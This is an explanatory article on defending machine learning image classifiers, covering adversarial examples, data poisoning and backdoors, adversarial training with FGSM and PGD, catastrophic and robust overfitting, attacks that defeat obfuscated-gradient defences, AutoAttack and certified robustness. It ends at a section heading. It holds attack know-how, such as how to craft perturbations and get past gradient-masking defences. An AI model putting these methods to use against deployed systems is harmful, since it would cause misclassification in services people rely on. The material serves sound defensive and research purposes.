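# Adversarial training, fuzz testing and code review as defences for machine learning systems

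## The parts of a machine learning system and the defence that acts on each

A machine learning system is a program whose behaviour comes partly from code that people wrote and partly from numbers that a training procedure computed from data. Either part can have flaws that an attacker can exploit. Advice on securing these systems often groups three defences: adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against it; fuzzing, which runs a program or model on many generated inputs and records the failures; and code review, in which someone other than the author reads a code change before the project accepts it. Fuzzing and code review come from ordinary software development, so it is unclear how much either can find in a model whose behaviour nobody wrote down.

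A service that identifies road signs in users' photographs is one example of a machine learning system. A file parser converts each uploaded file into a grid of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. A numerical library such as TensorFlow or PyTorch combines that grid with the model's weights, which are numbers learned in training, to calculate a score for every kind of sign. The service returns the name of the sign with the highest score. Before the service opened, the engineers' training code set the weights using the training data, a large collection of photographs, each labelled with the correct sign. The code compared the model's answers with the labels and adjusted the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the error.

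### A crash, a wrong answer and a hidden trigger

An implementation bug is an error in the code that trains, loads or runs a model. For example, an image parser might set aside memory for the size declared in a file's header without checking that the data fit. If an attacker uploads a file that declares 100 by 100 pixels but contains data for a much larger picture, the parser writes past the end of that memory. This may only crash the service, but it can also put the attacker's bytes somewhere that the program later executes. The bug doesn't depend on the model's weights, and the same parser would fail in a photo album program. A programmer can fix it by adding the missing check.

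Suppose an attacker takes a valid photograph of a stop sign and changes each pixel by a few brightness levels out of 256, choosing the changes so that the model answers "speed limit". The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input changed on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. The parser still reads the file correctly, and the library still does the arithmetic correctly. The wrong answer is a model-level failure, which means wrong or harmful behaviour that comes from what the model learned while the code runs as written, so there is no faulty line of code to repair. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists among the well-known cases stop signs that models took for speed limit signs and autonomous vehicles that swerved into the oncoming lane.

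A backdoor takes more preparation. To save time, the engineers download a model that somebody else trained. Its publisher had added some photographs of stop signs with a small blue dot in one corner to the training data and labelled them "speed limit". Corrupting training data so that the trained model misbehaves is called poisoning. Here it produced a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The model identifies ordinary signs as well as any other model does, so the engineers' accuracy test won't reveal the backdoor unless a test picture happens to contain the dot. This is a model-level failure too. Poisoning can also simply make a model worse at everything, and an attacker with access to the weights can plant a backdoor without poisoning by changing them directly.

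These attackers have very different powers. One can send arbitrary bytes, one can compute small changes to a picture, and one controls how a model came to be. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker knows, may change and wants. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks along similar lines, by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and also by the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens. For altered images a common threat model has a simple mathematical form. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the original picture and $y$ for its correct label. The attacker wins by finding a picture $x'$ such that

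$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon,$$

where the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change to an input that the threat model allows. "Robust" means little until someone supplies these terms. A model that withstands a faint change to every pixel may still fail when someone puts a sticker on the sign, because the sticker changes a few pixels by a lot.

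### What each defence takes in and produces

Adversarial training requires a model, its labelled training data and a method of attack. The training code alters the training pictures to raise the model's error, then adjusts the weights to lower the error on the altered pictures (a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation). This changes only the weights, so it does not fix faults in the surrounding code, such as a missing check in the parser.

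A fuzzer takes a program, a rule for recognising failure and usually some sample files. It generates random or altered inputs, runs the program on each, and often keeps those that reach code no earlier input had reached. It produces a list of inputs that cause failures, but an engineer still has to find and fix the cause. In the sign service, fuzzing would usually target the parser and the numerical library, though researchers have also applied it to trained models, using altered pictures instead of broken files.

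Code review acts on the parts of the system that people write. A reviewer reads a proposed change to the source code, which leads to comments, corrections and a decision to accept or reject it. Reviewers can learn almost nothing from reading a weights file, because it holds millions of numbers that no person chose. They can, however, notice and object when a script downloads its model from an unknown publisher.

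| Part of the sign service | Where it comes from | Defence that acts on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File parser | Programmers, usually outside the company | Fuzzing, code review |
| Numerical library | Programmers, usually outside the company | Fuzzing, code review |
| Training code | The service's own engineers | Code review |
| Training data | Photographs and labels from many sources | None directly; review reaches only the scripts that collect them |
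| Weights | The training procedure, or a download | Adversarial training |
| Prediction | The weights applied to an upload | Fuzzing of the model, which finds wrong answers but does not correct them |

### Why a learned function mostly lacks a specification

Every test needs an oracle, a rule for deciding whether an output is wrong. For ordinary software, the oracle can come from a specification, a written account of what the program must do. For example, a tester can compare an image parser's behaviour with the published specification for the image format. Almost any program can also be tested against a cruder rule, that it must not crash or write outside its own memory, whatever the input. A fuzzer can apply this rule to millions of runs without a person checking any of them.

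Engineers train image classifiers on labelled examples because nobody has written a rule for which grids of numbers are stop signs. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so even a very large set of labelled pictures covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Strictly speaking, each label gives the correct answer for only one picture.

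Testers therefore use an approximate rule that a small enough change to a picture should not change the model's answer. This rule works as an oracle only for small changes, because altering enough pixels will turn a 30 sign into an 80 sign, and then the model should change its answer. A few properties of the classifier do have exact rules. For instance, its scores should add up to one if they are meant as probabilities, but a classifier can satisfy that rule and still mistake every stop sign for a speed limit sign.

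*Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2022), a survey of secure development, separates defects inherent in a system from attacks by outsiders. It cites earlier work that describes control as passing from source code to data, which is a problem for any method that starts from source code. NIST's guidance for developers, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), explains that engineers can track versions of the code that defines a model and reproduce what it builds, but the final weights exist only after training, and records of everything that went into them have gaps. It advises developers to apply secure practices fully where possible and as far as they can elsewhere, and to document which parts remain uncovered.

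### The security development lifecycle and its extension to models

The habit of naming review and testing together comes from ordinary software security. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) gives the history from inside Microsoft. In July 2001 a worm called CodeRed spread through the company's web server software because a single faulty line allowed a buffer overflow, the same kind of error as in the sign service's parser. In January 2002 Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months and paired security experts with developers to fix known security bugs. This led to the security development lifecycle, a routine of secure coding, review and testing meant to catch vulnerabilities before a product ships.

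Siva Kumar and colleagues report 45% fewer vulnerabilities in Windows Vista than in Windows XP, and 91% fewer in SQL Server 2005 than in SQL Server 2000. These figures compare reported flaws in different products before and after the lifecycle was adopted, so they cannot isolate its effect. However, the drop for SQL Server is hard to attribute to chance. By 2020, 122 organisations had adopted the lifecycle in some form.

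The same paper examines what each step of the routine would look like for a model. Tools for attacking a running model already existed, and the paper proposed running them automatically whenever developers change the system, as they do with ordinary tests. Static analysis, in which a tool searches source code for known patterns of error without running it, had hardly any counterpart for attacks on models. *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, similarly concludes that conventional controls remain necessary but machine learning needs additional ones. One of these, listed alongside the conventional controls, is adversarial training, which puts adversarial examples into training datasets. ENISA cautions that nobody had validated the additional controls in depth.

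### What practitioners were doing

The usual reference for the state of practice in 2020 is an interview study by Siva Kumar and colleagues, who spoke to a model developer and a person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. They report in the introduction that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools to secure their models, but in the detailed findings they report 22 of 25, because three government organisations did not answer the question satisfactorily. The second figure is safer to use. Only five of the 28 claimed a working knowledge of attacks on models. The sample left out startups and leaned towards security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare, so industry at large may well have been less prepared.

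Ten organisations chose poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most, and two chose adversarial examples. None chose the exploitation of software dependencies, the category that would include a flaw in the sign service's parser. (The published counts add up to 29, although there were only 28 organisations, and each could name only one attack, so the counts don't show what else worried them.) The most common choice was therefore an attack on training data, the part of the system that the three defences reach least. The interviewers suggest that this may be because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter and became abusive within a day.

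Even a perfectly written library will accurately run a model that is vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Many security analysts also confused flaws in a library's code with flaws in the model when they assumed that TensorFlow and PyTorch were inherently secure against adversarial manipulation because large companies publish them.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues found similar confusion in a later study, *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), for which they interviewed 21 practitioners. Nearly all of them neither assessed nor monitored such threats, and they judged models by accuracy and similar scores. One described testing a model by promising a treat to any colleague who could break it. Another believed that adversarial examples could arise only if an intruder got deep into the company's systems, which is wrong for any service that accepts uploads. Security teams often worked apart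 from the people who built the models, and defences that reduced accuracy or took extra time tended to get lower priority.

Grosse and colleagues (2023) surveyed a larger group, 139 practitioners, in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. The number of defences an organisation had put in place depended on its exposure to threats or on how likely it thought it was to be targeted, and individuals who already knew about machine learning security perceived the threats differently. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that concern about attacks on models was significantly associated with education (p = 0.017) and work experience (p = 0.035) in security, but not in machine learning (p = 0.101 and 0.056). They had only twelve respondents, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference, and in a sample that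 small the difference between 0.035 and 0.056 means little. None of these studies repeats the 2020 question about tools, so they cannot show how much the situation has changed since then.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST's current taxonomy, the 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues, catalogues attacks, mitigations and the known limits of those mitigations. Organisations can choose whether to follow it and what level of risk to accept. It excludes design and implementation flaws that cause failures without an attacker.

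The guidance by Booth and colleagues is closer to a list of tasks, and it covers generative and other large general-purpose models rather than image classifiers. They recommend that developers include adversarial samples in training and testing data, a medium-priority task. They also recommend that organisations decide whether to use code review, automated code analysis or both, and that their policies cover the code for models. Scanning every model for malware and backdoors is a high-priority task, but they do not explain how to find a backdoor in a model's weights. They suggest testing methods including penetration testing, red teaming (a deliberate attempt by testers to break the system) and adversarial testing. Their list does not include fuzzing, but it is not meant to be complete. They also call for new tests whenever developers retrain a model or add new data sources.

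ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) became a European standard in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. It requires developers to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs, and to test every model they release as part of a security assessment. It does not name adversarial training, fuzzing or code review, so developers can choose the method. Developers who train on public data must also record where the data came from and how they obtained it, because poisoned data is likely to be discovered after training, "if at all".

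## How adversarial training works and what it protects against

Adversarial training addresses a weakness that even the simplest models have. Suppose a linear classifier takes 1,000 pixels as input, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and labels the image a stop sign if the score is above zero. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and one photograph of a stop sign scores 0.25. An attacker may change each pixel by at most ε = 8/255, or eight brightness levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

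The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one, by the full amount each time. (This ignores pixels that are already black or white.) Each change lowers the score by only about 0.0003, but there are 1,000 of them and they all push the same way. The total drop is

$$\varepsilon \sum_j |w_j| = \frac{8}{255} \times 1000 \times 0.01 \approx 0.314.$$

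The score falls from 0.25 to about −0.06, so the answer flips. A change of six brightness levels would have lowered the score by 0.235, which is too little to flip the answer, but seven levels would have been enough.

Random noise of the same strength typically moves this classifier's score by only about 0.01 (ε × 0.01 × √1000), because each pixel independently has an equal chance of getting brighter or darker and most of the changes cancel. A model can cope well with grainy photographs and still fail against an attacker. With weights of a given size, the attacker's effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the effect of noise grows only with the square root of that number.

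Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks fail for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly. When they attacked a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, changing pixels by up to a quarter of the brightness scale raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The explanation is less secure for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that these are markedly less linear in the direction of an attack than in random directions, which contradicts the explanation's assumption. The arithmetic above, which is exact for linear models, is therefore only a rough guide for deep networks.

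### The min-max objective and one training step

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low score. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst version of each picture that the threat model allows:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big).$$

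Here θ stands for the weights, ℓ for the loss, and δ for the change to picture $x_i$, whose correct label is $y_i$. The L∞ norm, $\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) put this objective at the centre of work on robust networks in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They trace problems of this form, though, back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s.

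For the linear classifier the inner maximum has an exact formula. Write $s(x)$ for the score and let the label $y$ be 1 for a stop sign and −1 for anything else. With the usual logistic loss, the worst case is

$$\log\Big(1 + e^{-\left(y\,s(x) \,-\, \varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|\right)}\Big).$$

In effect, adversarial training subtracts 0.314 from the margin of every picture before it computes the loss. For the stop sign above, this raises the loss from 0.58 to 0.73. Training can reduce that loss by separating the classes more widely or by shrinking the sum of the absolute weights. Shrinking that sum makes the classifier depend less on a thousand faint cues that an attacker can change all at once.

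A deep network has no such formula, so the training code has to search for a bad δ. One training step goes as follows:

1. The code takes a batch of labelled pictures, often 128 of them.
2. It sets the change δ for each picture to zero, or to a random value within the budget.
3. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss.
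4. It moves each pixel a small step in the harmful direction and cuts back any change that exceeds ε. It may repeat steps 3 and 4 several times.
5. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered pictures and their original labels, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

The next batch needs a new search, because an alteration that caused an error with the old weights may not cause one with the new weights. Adversarial examples computed once and added to the training data would soon become outdated.

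Step 5 treats the altered pictures as fixed, even though changing the weights also changes which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions, provided the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for real networks, but in the experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

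### One large step or several small ones

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the cheapest search, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of full size:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big).$$

For the linear classifier, FGSM gives exactly the attack worked out above. For a deep network, it amounts to assuming that the loss keeps rising in a straight line to the edge of the budget. With ε = 0.25, FGSM made an ordinary network misclassify 89.4% of the altered pictures from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained the same kind of network with equal emphasis on clean and FGSM-altered pictures, and its error rate under FGSM was 17.9%. Its average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%. Training on pictures with random noise of the same size barely helped (error rates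 of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise), as one would expect if noise mostly cancels out.

The drop to 17.9% is less reassuring than it looks, because Goodfellow and colleagues tested the network with the same one-step attack that they had used to train it. Mądry and colleagues used a stronger search, projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

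$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \operatorname{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x + \delta^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big).$$

The "projection" is the clipping, which returns any oversized change to the edge of the budget. PGD can follow a curved loss, but it may stop where the loss is higher than at nearby points without being the highest within the budget. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test pictures. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses and no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies only on gradients. They also conceded that there could be isolated points with a much higher loss that PGD had not found.

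Their main test with photographs used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. They trained a large network with seven PGD steps of two brightness levels each and a budget of eight levels, then attacked it in several ways. The first row below shows the network's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test pictures it classified correctly. The other rows show its robust accuracy, the share it still classified correctly under the stated attack.

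| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |

A network of this design reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. Under attack, the robust network still got more than half of the pictures wrong, and Mądry and colleagues called the result "still far from satisfactory". On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, their network kept 89.3% robust accuracy against an attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Network size mattered a great deal, and some small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every picture.

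### The extra computation

Most of the extra work in adversarial training is computing gradients, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. Ordinary training computes one gradient per batch, for the weights. FGSM training computes two, one for the pixels and one for the weights, so it should take about twice as long. PGD training with seven steps computes eight.

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports timings that fit this estimate closely. It compares FGSM and PGD with "free" adversarial training, an earlier method that uses each batch several times in a row and takes the pixel gradient and the weight gradient from the same pass. One epoch (the equivalent of one run through the training data) therefore takes about as much computation as an epoch of ordinary training. Each method was timed on a single consumer graphics card until it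 reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255.

| Training method | Gradient passes per batch | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Free" | 1 | 13.08 | 80 | 17.44 |
| FGSM with a random start | 2 | 25.36 | 15 | 6.34 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 8 | 104.94 | 10 | 17.49 |

The original PGD code by Mądry and colleagues took almost 83 hours on the same hardware. Most of the reduction to six minutes came from a better training schedule, lower-precision arithmetic and a different network, which also cut PGD training to 17 minutes. Using FGSM instead of PGD sped up training by a factor of less than three. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, FGSM training took 12 hours on four cards and reached 43% robust accuracy with a smaller budget of 2/255.

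Adversarial training still takes a lot of memory and computation for large models. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, start from an already trained model and update only the 5% or so of its weights that the adversarial loss affects most. This saves memory but does not reduce computation, because their code still has to run the attack and compute the full gradient to update any of the weights.

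### Catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting

Before 2020 many researchers had tried FGSM training and found that it gave no protection against PGD. Wong and colleagues reproduced this failure by training a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, starting each search from zero. The network classified 85.18% of clean pictures correctly but 0.00% under a 50-step PGD attack. It had been fairly robust earlier in training, then lost all its robustness to PGD within a couple of epochs, a collapse they named catastrophic overfitting. The network performed well against FGSM throughout, so a developer who tested only with the training attack would not have noticed the collapse.

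Wong and colleagues attribute the collapse to the limited range of altered pictures used in training. When FGSM starts from zero, it changes each pixel by exactly ε up, exactly ε down or not at all. A network can learn the right answers for those changes and remain vulnerable to the ones in between, which PGD tended to find when they ran it on a collapsed network. Starting each search from a random point inside the budget raised robust accuracy from zero to 44.01%, and a slightly longer step of 10/255 raised it to 46.06%. Robust accuracy fell back to 0.00% with a step of 16/255, which pushes every pixel to the edge of the budget wherever it started.

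The random start only partly solved the problem. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that with a budget of 16/255, FGSM training with a random start gave 22.24% robust accuracy, against 30.65% for PGD training. The same paper offers a different explanation for why the random start helps, which is that it makes the total change smaller on average, so FGSM's straight-line guess is more accurate. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start only postponed the collapse, from about the 20th epoch to the 70th. The collapse can at least be detected with little computation. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training pictures after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy suddenly dropped. With this check, the version that starts at zero reached 38.86% robust accuracy.

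PGD training can also overfit, but more slowly. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy throughout training. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight adjustments), then fell to 48.6% by the end. Meanwhile, the network kept improving on attacked versions of its training pictures. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting. It differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which the network fails under PGD even on its training pictures.

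Rice and colleagues found that the best remedy for overfitting was to stop training early. Plain PGD training, stopped at its peak, reached 56.8% robust accuracy. This matched the 56.6% for TRADES, a later method that balances clean against robust error and that researchers had regarded as a clear advance. When TRADES ran to the end, its robust accuracy also fell, to 49.4%. Several other standard remedies did no better than early stopping, with the partial exception of training with additional unlabelled pictures. The peak figures are slightly inflated because Rice and colleagues used the test pictures to choose when to stop. A developer would have to use a separate set of pictures.

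Researchers still disagree about the cause. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained 60 robust networks of the same design in six different ways and looked for training pictures that all 60 got wrong. They found 5,217 such pictures for a medium-sized design and 1,559 for a much larger one. They argue that a network that cannot robustly learn these pictures memorises their noise instead, which makes it less accurate on new pictures. Their proof covers a simplified two-layer network that learns from another network's answers, so for ordinary adversarial training the explanation is plausible but not established.

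### Defences that only appeared to work

Adversarial training had many alternatives in its early years, and most failed in a similar way. PGD needs a gradient that leads towards a higher loss, so a defence that spoils the gradient will do well in a test with PGD, even if equally small changes to each picture can still cause errors.

Suppose the road sign service rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before the model sees it. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to move in. A tester who relied on PGD would wrongly conclude that the service was very robust. Because the rounded picture is almost the same as the original, an attacker can apply the rounding when computing the model's answer and leave it out when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step but still good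 enough for the attack to work over many steps.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, developed this attack and two others. They averaged the gradient over many random draws to attack defences that alter the picture at random. Other defences process the picture in a long loop, which can make gradients extremely small or extremely large. To attack these, they rewrote the problem in different variables to avoid the loop. Researchers call an attack adaptive when its designer builds or tunes it for the defence under test.

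Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading conference. All nine were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the model (a white-box attacker), but none had a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Under each defence's own threat model, accuracy fell to zero for four of the seven, to 5% and 9% for two more, and to 55% for the last. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training. Under attack, the method of Mądry and colleagues still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, almost exactly what they had claimed. The second method, which reused adversarial examples from an earlier network, classified 15% correctly when the attacker was allowed to change each picture half as much.

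The study also lists five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- An attacker without access to the weights does better than one who has them.
- The attack sometimes fails even when it may change the picture without limit.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not help the attacker.

None of these should happen if the gradient attack is working properly. Mądry and colleagues illustrate the usefulness of such checks with an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy with a budget of 0.7. But an attacker who may change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any picture a uniform grey, leaving no sign for a classifier to recognise.

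Passing the checks proves little, however. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some defences that inject random noise obfuscate gradients without showing them. Athalye and colleagues had themselves cautioned that the list might be incomplete. Defenders are at a disadvantage because they have to rule out every method of attack, when a single successful one is enough to break a defence.

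### AutoAttack and RobustBench

By 2020 the field needed a way to test defences that did not depend on how hard their inventors had tried to break them. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that need no manual tuning and maximise different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that help, so it still works when the gradient is spoiled. A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The four attacks together are stronger than any one alone because some attacks fail badly on some models, and two attacks with the same overall success rate often succeed on different pictures.

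Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, with more than 120 evaluated models and a library for downloading many of them. They report that in a large study, AutoAttack produced lower robust accuracies than the original publications for almost all the defences. Because AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks that does not adapt to each defence, the leaderboard also gives the best known accuracy for each one, which can be lower if somebody has found a better attack (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022). According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench remains the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but it leaves out ordinary models and so does not show how much clean accuracy the robust ones lost.

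Scores from separate papers are poor evidence of progress. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2017, Rice and colleagues 56.8% in 2020, and Wang and colleagues 43.60% in 2026, all with a budget of about 8/255. These differences do not mean that robustness rose and then fell, because the tests differed. Rice and colleagues attacked with 10 PGD steps and the other two groups with 20. Wang and colleagues also used a different type of network, fine-tuned for an experiment on which weights matter. Setting the most important 5% of its weights to zero reduced robust accuracy to 3.70%, whereas removing a random 5% left it at 39.48%. Lee and Chung still describe adversarial training as the most effective empirical defence.

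### Attacks outside the trained threat model

All the figures so far come from tests that resemble the training, with changes of limited size to every pixel of pictures from the same collection. An attacker does not have to keep to those limits. Mądry and colleagues also tested their networks with other size limits. The networks did at least as well when the limit was smaller than in training, but with a larger one, the MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply just past the value it had trained on.

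The attacker can also distribute the change differently. Another common measure of its size is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the 1,000-pixel example, changing every pixel by eight brightness levels gives an L2 norm of about 0.99, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker held to the same L2 norm could instead turn a single pixel from black to almost white. Training with the L∞ limit never includes images changed this way. Athalye and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that this training gives only limited robustness under other measures of distance.

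The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues seemed to be an exception, because it kept good accuracy under large L2 changes. They tested this only with PGD, though, and obfuscated gradients have made other defences look stronger than they were, so the result would be more convincing if a second kind of attack confirmed it. Training can also include several kinds of perturbation at once, and Wong and colleagues cite two attempts from 2019, by Tramèr and Boneh and by Maini, Wong and Kolter. The designer still has to choose the kinds in advance, so training would cover stickers on road signs only if someone had thought of them first.

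A deployed system also meets data that differ from its training data. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) tested this in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* with five designs of deepfake detector, a classifier that decides whether a picture of a face is genuine. They trained every detector on one dataset, FaceForensics++, with 80% clean and 20% adversarial pictures. They made the adversarial pictures with FGSM, PGD, FPBA (an attack made for detectors of generated images) or all three. They then attacked the detectors with a budget of 9/255, using pictures from the same dataset and from another, Celeb-DF-V2.

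They report the attack success rate, which here is the share of attacked pictures that the detector misclassifies. The figures below are percentages averaged over the five detectors and three attacks. "Same design" means that the attacker computed the changes on a detector of the same type as the target.

| Adversarial pictures used in training | Same data, same design | Same data, other design | Other data, same design | Other data, other design |
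| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| PGD | 20.2 | 34.2 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| FGSM | 31.5 | 37.1 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| All three attacks | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| All three attacks, computed on all five designs | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

Adversarial training helps greatly on the original dataset, and some of the benefit extends to attacks that were not used in training. Detectors trained on FGSM and FPBA pictures misclassified 29.7% of PGD pictures, compared with 99.6% for detectors without adversarial training. On the other dataset, attacks succeeded more often against every adversarially trained detector in the table than against those without adversarial training, and for FGSM the increase was about 10 to 13 percentage points. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors had learned to recognise the traces that particular attacks leave in particular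 data.

Part of the 50 to 60% attack success rate on Celeb-DF-V2 is ordinary error, because the detectors were already weaker on that dataset without any attack and the rate also counts pictures they would have got wrong anyway. The same is true for the detectors without adversarial training, so the lack of benefit is probably real. The 1.1% is harder to take at face value, because Serrano and colleagues computed all the test attacks on detectors that had not had adversarial training, then applied the altered pictures to the hardened ones. In an earlier test of this kind on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues found that their robust network kept 86.0% accuracy against changes computed on an ordinary copy, but only 50.0% against changes computed on the network itself. An attacker who could compute gradients on the hardened detectors would very likely succeed far more often than 1.1% of the time.

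### Empirical robustness and certificates

Robust accuracy measured with PGD or AutoAttack is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, the share of pictures for which no allowed change produces a wrong answer, because a better attack may succeed where these fail. A certificate is a proof that no change within a given budget will alter the model's answer for a particular picture. The share of pictures that have a certificate and are classified correctly is therefore a lower limit on true robust accuracy.

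For the linear classifier, the proof is one line long. An attacker can lower the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so a picture is safe whenever its margin exceeds that product. The stop sign with a margin of 0.25 is certified safe against changes of up to six brightness levels, where the product is 0.235, but it has an adversarial example at seven.

Exact robustness is much harder to compute for deep networks. Wong and colleagues certified two small MNIST networks with mixed-integer linear programming, which translates the network into linear constraints with an on-off variable for each unit and searches exhaustively for a harmful change. For a budget of 0.1, their PGD-trained network had 97.66% robust accuracy under a PGD attack and 96.7% by exact calculation, so the attack overestimated robustness by about one percentage point. The calculation was too large to finish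 in reasonable time for a budget of 0.3, or for networks built for anything bigger than MNIST.

Other methods give up exactness to handle larger networks. Rice and colleagues list several, including interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of each unit's possible values, and randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and picks the most common label. These methods may fail to certify a picture that is safe. In 2020 Wong and colleagues judged that certified defences worked on networks of reasonable size but guaranteed less robustness than adversarial training showed in experiments. A certificate also holds only for the threat model in its proof.

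## What adversarial training costs in accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a network worse at classifying ordinary pictures, by about eight percentage points in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found a larger drop, from 93.81% to 83.51%, in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). But adversarial training also raised accuracy under a PGD attack with a perturbation budget of about 8/255, from 0.00% to 43.51%.

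Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. Suppose that attackers send a share $q$ of all uploads to the road sign service and that every error costs the same. On the figures from Yang and colleagues, the robust network makes fewer errors overall only if

$$q \times 43.51 > (1-q) \times 10.30,$$

which means that attackers must send at least 19% of the uploads. If one successful attack does as much harm as 100 ordinary mistakes, the threshold falls to about 0.24%. Yang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car will mostly meet ordinary signs, so its designer may well choose the more accurate network and do without robustness.

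Researchers disagree about whether the loss of accuracy from adversarial training is unavoidable. No training method can remove a loss that comes from the data themselves, but one caused by current methods or a shortage of data should shrink as methods improve and datasets grow.

### A problem in which the two goals conflict

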